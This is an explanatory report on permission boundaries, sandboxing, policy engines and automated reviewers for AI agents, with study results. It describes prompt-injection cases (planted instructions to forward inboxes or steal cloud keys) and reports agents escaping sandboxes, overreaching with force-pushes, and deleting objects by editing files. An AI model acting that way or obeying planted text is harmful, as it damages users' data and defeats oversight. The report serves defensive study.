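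The study was a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Four categories may also have been too broad for people to commit to "never". Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the standing-rules group only. That probably doesn't account for the result, because among the people recruited before then, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval, though only 16 of them wrote rules.

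A rule against deleting things works only if the software can identify which tools delete. This is difficult in practice, but Yan avoided the problem in the simulation by specifying those tools by hand. A separate test used a language model to label tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as human annotators for 69% of 100 tools it had not seen before, many of them deliberately hard. In a simulation on the labeled tools, "never" rules that relied on the model's labels failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% that they shouldn't have.

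Sending the model's least confident answers to the user reduced the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. The action labels changed between runs for half of the ten difficult tools that Yan tested repeatedly. The model also judged what a tool can do in general, so it couldn't distinguish a safe use of a versatile tool from a dangerous one.

### Rules by developers

Developers make the opposite mistake. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing the agent to run some shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer. According to the company, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad in practice, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives.

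Anthropic doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all users, as the near match with 49.5% suggests, almost everyone who wrote a shell rule had allowed practically anything; otherwise, about half had.

These developers weren't necessarily careless. A programmer's agent may need to run Python all day, and a rule that matches only the beginning of a command can't separate harmless programs from harmful ones. Realistically, the developer must either allow all of them or answer a prompt for each. Claude Code's automated review mode now ignores such broad rules because they would let commands skip the reviewer, but it still applies narrower ones.

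Yan's participants left most decisions for later, while many developers made one early decision that covered nearly everything. Neither approach did much to separate the actions people wanted from those they didn't. In the shop, the first would be like a rule that sends every refund to the clerk, and the second like a rule that approves every refund.

### Deriving the boundary from the task

If people write poor rules, software might work out the right permissions for each task. One approach starts from the permissions that online services already offer. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that takes the agent's plan, finds the smallest set of permissions that would allow it, and asks the user to grant any that are missing. For each permission v on a service's list, the system sets x(v) to 1 if it requests that permission and 0 if not. It then minimizes the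 total cost

Σ cost(v) · x(v),

subject to the condition that at least one chosen permission covers each step of the plan. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it unlocks. A solver is useful here because permissions overlap. In Google Calendar, for example, 24 of 37 operations are available through more than one route.

MiniScope can catch an agent that starts asking for more access. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to answer an email that contains a planted instruction to delete it afterwards. Deleting the email requires full access to the mailbox, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed such a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues state that the system doesn't protect against misuse within a permission already granted.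 If the shop's agent has permission to issue refunds, MiniScope can't distinguish a good refund from a bad one.

Choosing the "smallest" set is also partly a matter of judgment. Counting operations gives reading and deleting equal weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is only one best answer. Two sets can each be minimal and still expose different things, so someone has to decide which exposure is worse.

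A second approach is to predict which permissions a task needs from its wording. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model on tasks from an invented company, each labeled with the permissions it needed. On 100 new tasks, the model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% and withheld a necessary one in 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, granted too much in 42% and too little in 11%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use that included withholding necessary access in fewer than 10% of tasks, and neither model met the standard at any setting. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found both kinds of error in leading models.

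Even so, predicting permissions from the task removed far more unnecessary access than the usual method of assigning them by job role. Role limits alone removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted access the agents would otherwise have held, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. The 84.4% includes permissions the model withheld by mistake, so Noyan cautions that it can be interpreted only alongside the false denials. The prediction also depends on the task description, so if an attacker can alter the description, the model will grant the permissions the altered version needs.

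The most precise method is PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose. It authorizes particular requests rather than kinds of request. For example, a user might tell an agent, "If my Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account."

1. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't change it, and both banks receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the transfer: pay the Citi card a quarter of its balance, provided the balance is above $1,000.
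3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's record. Chase verifies the signature, confirms that the balance is above $1,000, divides it by four, and compares the amount and recipient with the request.
5. If everything matches, Chase makes the payment. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to proceed.

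Only the second step relies on a model's judgment, and that model receives only the task and a list of tools. Text planted in an email or web page can mislead the agent without changing what Chase expects. The authorization covers only this task, so the agent has no general permission to make transfers afterwards.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 requests that departed from them, for instance by changing an amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 requests. It let 71 tasks run without interruption in their original wording. The other 29 left out a detail or included something the agent would have to interpret, such as which channels were "necessary" when adding a colleague. After the researchers rewrote the tasks to state everything explicitly, all 100 ran.

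"Stopped" here means the system asked the user. A person who approves prompts by habit could still let the wrong payment through, although the prompt would at least show the actual amount and recipient. The 29 interruptions are probably a better guide to everyday use than the perfect score on rewritten tasks, since people seldom specify everything. PAuth also needs the services, or a trusted intermediary, to run the checks, and it lets them read the user's task.

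PAuth is precise when the principal has already made the decision. The shop could tell its agent to refund order 1182 in full, and the payment service could check the amount against the price. But PAuth treats a value that depends on a model's judgment as unpredictable, so if the shop told its agent to refund customers with fair complaints, PAuth would ask the shop about every refund.

Rather than find the right permissions at the start, Parkinson and colleagues would let them expand and contract as the agent works. Under their proposal, called elastic least privilege, an agent permanently holds a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to an outer limit set by its owner. Each loan expires, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

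s × Σ h · w,

where the sum runs over the borrowed permissions. The weight w reflects how powerful a permission is, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The factor h rises when the agent keeps asking, and s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. One such combination is reading untrusted text, seeing private data and being able to send information out. An agent that already has two of the three pays triple, and no budget can buy the third.

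In the paper's worked example, an agent repairing a failing build first borrows permission to read the code, requests write access once it has a diagnosis, and returns both when it has finished. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. When the agent later reads planted instructions to collect and publish private code, it gains access to eight private repositories before it has too few units left for a ninth, but a ban on combining certain permissions stops it from publishing anything.

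The numbers in the example were chosen for illustration, and nobody has shown that agents would economize when they see the prices. The authors also acknowledge that the budget limits how long an agent holds access but not how much damage it does, since an agent can leak a file in seconds. The ban on combinations would also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public repository at the owner's request.

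### Whether experts would write better boundaries

Yan's participants were recruited for a ten-minute study, whereas an organization would normally have an administrator write its agent's permissions. There seems to be no experiment in which professional administrators did the same task, and none that measured how much harm their boundaries stop, so the evidence about them is indirect.

Much of the evidence on whether people write narrow permissions is discouraging. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, 99.8% of which had more access than they needed. People with technical training set up most such systems. Zhu and colleagues found six cases of excess permissions in the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For instance, ChatGPT's Gmail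 connector offered only reading features but requested permissions that also allowed it to change and delete mail. These figures measure unused access rather than harm, and the cloud and GitHub studies are older than most current agents. Still, they suggest that expertise alone doesn't produce narrow permissions.

Incentives may matter more than skill because, much as Saltzer and Schroeder observed, people notice missing access sooner than excess access. Permission names can mislead experts too. Zhu and colleagues found that in Microsoft's Outlook, the permission to read mail isn't a subset of the permission to read and write it, though it looks like one.

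Administrators have an advantage over Yan's participants when an agent does one job repeatedly, because they can study past cases before writing the boundary and the organization often has a policy already. Yang and colleagues could cover 128 tasks with eight sentences because the tasks came from just four kinds of maintenance work. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing a permission log regularly to add access that the agent often borrows and remove access it never uses.

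The shop's manager could probably write three good rules in an afternoon: one refund per order, no more than the customer paid, and only within 30 days of delivery. Software can check all three against the order database, and the first would stop the agent from splitting a $150 refund into two payments of $75. But none would stop the agent from refunding a customer who falsely claims that a kettle arrived cracked.

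## Enforcing the boundary outside the model

If the shop only writes the manager's three refund rules into the agent's instructions, the model has to apply them to itself. It may misread them, or a customer may persuade it to ignore them. Enforcement outside the model means that other software, which the agent can't alter, checks each action.

### One refund, from request to log

Suppose the shop's agent works by running short scripts on a computer the shop controls. A customer reports a cracked kettle, and the agent wants to run a script that reads the return form and refunds $64. With full enforcement, the tool call goes through five steps:

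1. The model writes a request containing the command it wants to run.
2. The harness compares the command with the shop's standing rules, then blocks it, asks the clerk or lets it through.
3. The operating system starts the script inside a sandbox. The script can use the returns folder and connect to the payment service, and nothing else. The same limits apply to any program the script starts.
4. The script needs a credential for the payment service. A separate program outside the sandbox holds the shop's main key and issues a temporary credential that works only for refunds. The payment service then applies its own checks, such as one refund per order.
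5. The harness records the request, the decision and the result in a log that the agent can't change.

Real products contain most of these pieces. In Claude Code, the harness enforces the permission rules. Anthropic notes that prompt instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. Anthropic says that in the cloud version, a program outside the sandbox keeps the user's GitHub login token and issues narrower credentials for use inside.

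The checks are in several places because each one has different information. Surapani and colleagues report that checks closer to the resource have more power to stop an action than checks closer to the model, but less information about the task and the reason for the request. The payment service processes every refund, but it may be able to identify only the credential that came with the request. A sandbox can stop a script from deleting the order records, but it can't determine whether the shop wanted a particular email sent.

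The log matters because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore propose that the harness write every entry. Each entry would include the time, the person responsible, the approval that covered the action and how often the agent had already used that approval. It would also contain a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that later changes or deletions could be detected. By contrast, in a study they cite of recorded agent runs, the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. With a log like that, the shop could tell that a refund went out but not whether the clerk had approved it.

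### Why the limit holds whatever the model intends

A rule check compares a request with a list. It doesn't interpret the customer's message, so nothing in the message can change its answer, no matter how many times an attacker tries. Models are harder to manipulate than they used to be, but a persistent attacker still sometimes succeeds. On one test of prompt injection, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses.

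*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this with an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can reach. The researchers put an agent in a compartment connected only to the functions its task required. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking work while reading material containing planted instructions. The instructions often fooled the model, GPT-4o mini, but the kernel blocked all 2,095 of its calls to functions outside the compartment.

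An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why this matters even with a much better model. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt, disguised as a routine request from a colleague, to paste into Claude Code. Its setup steps included reading the employee's cloud login keys and sending them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model had little reason to be suspicious because the instruction came from the user, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. A sandbox that hid the keys or blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft.

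Even perfect enforcement only stops actions outside the agent's scope. Let u be the share of harmful actions that fall outside the scope, and e the share of those that enforcement stops. The share the boundary blocks, b in the earlier formula, is then

b = u e.

In the earlier example, the shop needed b to be at least 90% to replace its clerk without increasing harm. If a fifth of the harmful actions are bad refunds that the payment service accepts, b can't exceed 80%, however good the enforcement is. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) reports a similar limit in a medical application. A redesign that included least-privilege access made attacks on report writing less successful for every model tested, but attackers could manipulate the diagnosis through the data fields just as effectively as before.

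Enforcement must also cover every route to a resource. A University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code can reach the same files through its built-in file tools and through the shell commands it runs. The sandbox restricts only the shell commands. If the shop uses the sandbox to hide its customer list, the agent can still open the list with the built-in reading tool unless a permission rule also forbids that.

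Rules that match the text of a command also leave gaps. For example, a script could get around the deletion rule. Anthropic's documentation states that such a rule isn't a security boundary and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic says a sandbox needs both file and network limits to be effective. Suppose the shop restricts the agent's scripts to the returns folder, which contains customers' names and addresses, but lets them connect to any website. A planted instruction could cause a script to send this information to any site. The shop could give the agent fewer files, but it can't withhold the ones the agent needs for its work.

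Now suppose the shop instead lets scripts connect only to the payment service but write to any file on the computer. The network limit would hold for the current command but might not for the next, because a script could change the settings that define the sandbox or replace a program that later runs outside it, where it has full network access. Anthropic warns that when file limits are off and commands run without approval, a command can edit startup files or Claude Code's own settings to widen its access the next time.

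File limits protect the network limits from tampering, and network limits keep the agent from sending out data it is allowed to read. Even with both in place, data can still leave through permitted connections.

### What an 84% cut in prompts measures

In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and change those in its working folder without asking, but network access is off by default. OpenAI's snapshot of its own Codex use is consistent with this finding.

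The 84% figure measures the reduction in permission prompts, not in incidents such as deleted files or leaked keys. A sandbox that allowed every action would eliminate prompts without preventing any harm. To estimate how much harm the boundary prevents, Anthropic would have to compare harmful actions in similar work with and without the sandbox, including any that happened inside it.

The prompts that were removed may have offered little protection, if engineers at work are about as attentive as Anthropic's testers were. But an agent that stops less often can do more in a day, and one engineer can run several at once. The figure is therefore better evidence that the number of actions, N, can grow than that a larger share of harmful actions is being blocked.

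### Three ways to contain an agent

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* described three designs, each for a different kind of user:

| Design | Product | What the agent can reach | Main reason for the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container on Anthropic's servers | claude.ai, when it runs code | Temporary files that last for one session | To protect Anthropic's systems and keep customers' data apart |
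| Operating-system sandbox | Claude Code | The user's files, with changes only in the working folder and no network by default | Developers need the agent on their own computer and can judge exceptions |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork, for general office work | Only the folders the user selects | Most users can't judge a shell command |

A container gives a program its own separate set of files and processes. On claude.ai, code runs in a container and never on the user's computer, so it can do very little damage there. But it also can't work directly on the user's files, which makes this design unsuitable for much of what people want from an agent.

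Claude Code originally relied only on approval prompts. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks and added the sandbox. The design still relies on the user, because a program outside the sandbox determines whether the limits apply to each command. A planted instruction or a tired user can cause that program to run a command without the limits.

Cowork's original version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. No component was allowed to grant an exception, and the user's passwords and keys stayed outside the virtual machine. This design suits people who can't be expected to evaluate shell code, probably including the shop's clerk.

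The stricter design was less reliable, though, because Cowork stopped working altogether if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the part that runs the model out of the virtual machine, so that Claude could still help the user fix the problem, and kept code execution inside. It also moved out the connectors installed on the user's computer, partly because some need local databases. Anthropic now treats those connectors like any other software the user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

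Anthropic reports that the standard components, such as the virtual machine software, held up well, and that the failures were in parts it built itself. For example, its network filter let an attacker take data out through an approved address. Outside researchers also found three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest, if a developer downloaded a project containing an attacker's settings file, Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the attacker's command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, but it now waits for the answer.

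An enforced limit holds regardless of the model's intentions only if the software enforcing it has no flaw the model can exploit. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and has observed that more capable models are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's models got past the isolation meant to contain them. The model's inclinations therefore still matter, because a model that looks for a way out will test the boundary more thoroughly than one that doesn't.

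### Progent: no wider access without approval

A sandbox controls files and connections, but it can't enforce rules about refunds or recipients. A policy engine applies such rules to each tool call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy engine that also controls how the rules may change during a task.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids a tool when the details of a request meet certain conditions. At the shop, a rule might allow the refund tool when the order number is 1182 and the amount is at most $64. When the agent makes a request, ordinary software checks the rules that forbid the tool, then the rules that allow it. It blocks any request that matches no rule and sends the agent an error message suggesting that it continue the task another way. The software makes this decision without a language model, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same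 result.

A language model does write the rules, based on the user's request, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That is a potential weakness, because the model may read planted instructions too. Progent's answer is to compare the old and new rules before any change takes effect. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

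meaning that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. A program called an SMT solver, which can prove whether logical conditions are compatible, checks this for every possible request. Progent applies a narrowing automatically, but anything else is an expansion and needs approval.

In the paper's main example, a user tells an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email.
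2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs three more tools for this, so the change is an expansion and requires approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, which is "alice". Progent narrows the rule so that messages can go only to that name. This needs no approval.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If it fools the model that proposes changes, that model asks to add the email-sending tool. The solver identifies an expansion, and the approver can refuse.
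5. The agent tries to forward the inbox anyway. No rule allows it, so Progent blocks the request, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of rule changes in AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would seldom have had to decide whether to allow one.

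These results came from tests that automatically approved every expansion, to represent a careless user. They are more impressive for not relying on careful review, but the rule against unapproved expansion contributed nothing to them. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which the language model wrote before reading anything an attacker could plant. Those rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When the researchers simulated a careful reviewer who rejected suspicious expansions, no attacks succeeded. But that reviewer was idealized, and the earlier studies of approval suggest that real reviewers would miss some attacks.

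*Trident* (2026) and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) both object that a planted instruction can lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The approval step prevents this from happening silently, so the objection now applies mainly when users approve changes too readily. Shi and colleagues tested three attacks on the update process, again approving every change, and found that successful attacks increased only slightly.

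They also acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task requires. For instance, if an agent's job is to book a hotel, a website might trick it into choosing one hotel over an equally valid one. They left two such attacks out of their AgentDojo tests, so the 1.0% doesn't cover them.

### AgenTRIM: limiting tools at each step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give an agent only the tools it needs for its next step. Before deployment, it inspects the agent's code and runs each tool to find out what the tool actually does. By default, it labels tools low-risk if they only read information and high-risk if they change something.

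While the agent works, AgenTRIM checks which tools the agent has requested. If the agent requests only low-risk tools, it can use any low-risk tool. If it requests only high-risk tools, it can use just the ones it named. If it requests both kinds, AgenTRIM delays the high-risk requests. A second language model then decides whether each high-risk call fits the task, based on a short summary of progress, so AgenTRIM is only partly a fixed boundary.

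| AgentDojo result, using GPT-4o | Without AgenTRIM | With AgenTRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 24.3% | 2.3% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 60.4% | 69.2% |

The agent with fewer tools probably completed more tasks because of the progress summary. Betser and colleagues noticed that the unmodified agent often got stuck calling the same tool repeatedly, and task completion dropped sharply when they removed the component that writes the summary. The gain doesn't show that tighter permissions make an agent more capable.

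Most of the attacks that still succeeded used one planted instruction, which told the agent to visit a particular website. Visiting a website counts as reading, so AgenTRIM treated it as low-risk, and the attack worked about half the time. When the researchers labeled every tool high-risk instead, agents completed far fewer tasks. They note that reading can itself be dangerous, as with medical records, and that an organization can change the labels.

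These figures don't show whether Progent or AgenTRIM is better, because the unprotected agents had different attack rates in the two tests, even though both used GPT-4o. Betser and colleagues also say, based on numbers from another group's paper, that Progent clearly reduced task completion, whereas Shi and colleagues report little loss.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the model ignored the planted instructions, rather than that the boundary stopped them. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded before Shi and colleagues added Progent, and 0.5% succeeded afterwards. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work, as though the attacker had full control of the model. This tests a boundary better, because an organization wants to know what happens when the model fails.

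### What enforcement costs

The boundary's most visible drawback is that it blocks some legitimate work. *Trident* includes a test in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something new. When nobody could approve exceptions, two strict systems, CaMeL and FIDES, stopped nearly all attacks but completed only 7.4% and 4.4% of the tasks, respectively, even without an attack. CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, while FIDES tracks which information is untrustworthy and limits what that information can influence. Both methods work badly when the agent needs to act on what it reads.

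User approvals recover some of the lost work. In runs that allowed at most one approval, FIDES completed 31% and 55% of tasks in two sets of tests, and *Trident*'s design completed 48% and 57%. No attack on *Trident*'s design succeeded unless an approval request had shown the user the attacker's action, so the remaining protection depends on the person who reads the request.

Enforcement also slows the agent down, mostly because of the extra language models rather than the rules. AgenTRIM increased the average time per task from 4.9 to 8.8 seconds and roughly doubled the cost, while Shah and Kathrotia's fixed checks took microseconds. Even the slower agent is much faster than a person who spends 33 seconds reviewing each action, so the added cost may matter more than the delay for many businesses.

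Upkeep is harder to measure. The system in *Bounded Agents* needed separate settings for each area of work in AgentDojo, including a way to classify actions and a list of forbidden combinations. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that an error in such a policy can break a useful function or create a new vulnerability. The shop would have to revisit its rules whenever it changed its payment service or gave the agent a new tool.

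Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Some companies found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export a log of events afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as monitoring the agent live.

These drawbacks all encourage people to weaken the boundary. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless someone turns it on, and if it can't start, the default is to run commands without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to run it again outside. Depending on the settings, a person or a second model decides, but a standing rule that allows the command also approves the retry without a prompt. A developer who allowed a download command to avoid repeated prompts may not realize that the rule also lets it run outside the sandbox. An administrator can disable these retries and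 require the sandbox to start, but must then find another way to handle each tool that doesn't work inside it.

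## Letting a second model approve actions

When an agent asks to run a command outside its sandbox, a person or a standing rule can decide whether to allow it, but people tire of reviewing requests and rules leave gaps. A third option is an automated reviewer that reads the request alongside the conversation. Claude Code, Codex and the coding program Cursor now all have one.

### What rules leave undecided

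Suppose the shop's agent asks to refund $64 on order 1182. The shop has authorized the refund if the customer wrote that the kettle arrived cracked, but not if the customer only asked when it would arrive. The payment service receives the same request and pays it in both cases, so only a check that includes the customer's message can distinguish them.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this distinction. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. Two contexts permitted the operation and two forbade it, for instance because someone had revoked the permission. Of eight automated reviewers, two gave the right answer in all 160 test cases. Another, a model that screens for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because a refund contains nothing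 offensive even when it is unauthorized.

The two reviewers with perfect scores were given the policy and the relevant evidence. Reviewers given less information do much worse. In *Same Action, Different Justification*, three models that received only the tool, its target and its parameters scored close to zero on pairs of identical actions that differed in how much authority someone had delegated to the agent.

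The same command can also have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers use to remove temporary files. What it deletes depends on a settings file in the project. In one project it removes only the build folder, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. A rule that matches the text of the command treats both cases alike, and so does a model that reads only that text.

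### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's automated reviewer is part of a setting called auto mode. Anthropic describes how it handles an action:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read and search files, run without review. So do commands that match one of the user's narrow "allow" rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. This keeps routine coding fast, and the user can check the edits later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the files.
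3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage considers the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

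The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive there. A separate program scans those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious. But if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell without the tool outputs whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the name.

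In such cases the reviewer is instructed to lean toward blocking the action. Anything the agent chooses for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches (separate lines of work on the same code) that the agent picked. By default, the reviewer trusts only the code repository the user is working in. An organization can specify which other services it trusts, which kinds of action to block and which exceptions to make. Auto mode therefore still has a written boundary, but a model interprets much of it.

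The August 2026 change of default covered most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a later version made auto mode the default on every plan.

### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions before releasing auto mode in March 2026:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
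| 52 real overreach actions | Overreach allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage made the product usable by cutting needless blocks from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions. But it also approved some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught, which raised the miss rate on real overreach from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, which is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so it excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may well be harder for a model to detect too.

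In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, and the reviewer treated the user's instruction as permission. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The shop could have the same problem if a manager approved one refund after the 30-day limit and the reviewer took that as permission for the next one.

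Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but each new version did more harm than good. The problem is hard partly because people do give consent indirectly. A reviewer that required the user to name every action would rarely assume consent the user hadn't given, but it would bring back most of the permission prompts that auto mode is supposed to remove.

A reviewer that catches 83% of harmful actions may be better or worse than the person it replaces. By the earlier arithmetic, 83% is just enough to match Anthropic's testers if the agent takes five times as many actions. Actual growth may be much smaller, since Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If actions also grew by 25%, the reviewer would need to catch only 31% of harmful ones to match those testers, but 81% to match the best-informed volunteers in the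 earlier study, who caught about 76%. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real use in the August 2026 announcement that also reported the study of 1,053 testers. The comparison used sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database.

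Harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures don't show how often serious harm occurs in all sessions. For each mode, the share of sessions that were both flagged and seriously harmful is

(share of sessions flagged) × (share of flagged sessions with serious harm),

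and Anthropic published only the second factor. Suppose its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged serious harm would then occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The comparison reverses if auto mode sessions were more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged. If they were less likely to be flagged, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the published one.

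Users also chose their mode, and some choose based on how risky the work is. In Anthropic's interviews with customers, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions contain more opportunities for grade 7 harm, and part of the 6.3% is due to the work rather than the method of approval. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which would give each one more chances to go wrong.

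The comparison is therefore weak evidence on its own. But it supports the same conclusion as the tester study, which has different flaws, so together they make it fairly likely that auto mode stops more harm than an ordinary user clicking through prompts.

### AmPermBench: 128 ambiguous requests

The first outside test gave a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, canceling jobs on a shared computer cluster, restarting services and deleting old files. They wrote 32 requests for each, varying how specific the wording was, how many objects the request might cover and how sensitive the system was. An answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to change.

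The requests were deliberately ambiguous. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel stale jobs for a range of tickets. The agent may cancel job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s, which belongs to someone else. The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode on simulated systems in April 2026 and had another model compare each change with the answer key. A person who rechecked 50 of those judgments agreed with 44.

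| Route | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Edits inside the project, not reviewed | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| Actions sent to the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Auto mode thus missed 81% of out-of-scope actions, against 17% in Anthropic's test. Two differences account for this, and a small formula separates them. If a share v of harmful actions reaches the reviewer, and the reviewer blocks a share d of those, it stops

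v d

of all harmful actions. In AmPermBench, v was 64% and d was 30%, so auto mode stopped 19%. If the reviewer had blocked 83% of the actions it received, as in March, auto mode would have stopped 53% and missed 47%. Unreviewed edits could therefore raise the miss rate from 17% to 47%, assuming that every action in Anthropic's sample had reached the reviewer. The rest of the rise, from 47% to 81%, came from requests that were harder to judge.

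The edits got through because the simulated systems kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often removed the object's entry from the file instead. Anthropic had assumed that dangerous actions mostly go through the shell. That is reasonable for ordinary source code, but some companies control live systems through project files, and an edit to those files can take effect before anyone looks at the version history.

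Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure or an estimate for everyday work, because they deliberately put authorized and unauthorized objects side by side. Their result does show that a reviewer can perform well on a company's past incidents and badly on vague requests, which are common in offices. Auto mode also made little difference to the outcome. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with no permission checks. Nobody has tested how well people would do on the same requests. A user who reads the prompt and recognizes a colleague's job might do better than the model.

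### Poor judgment or missing permission

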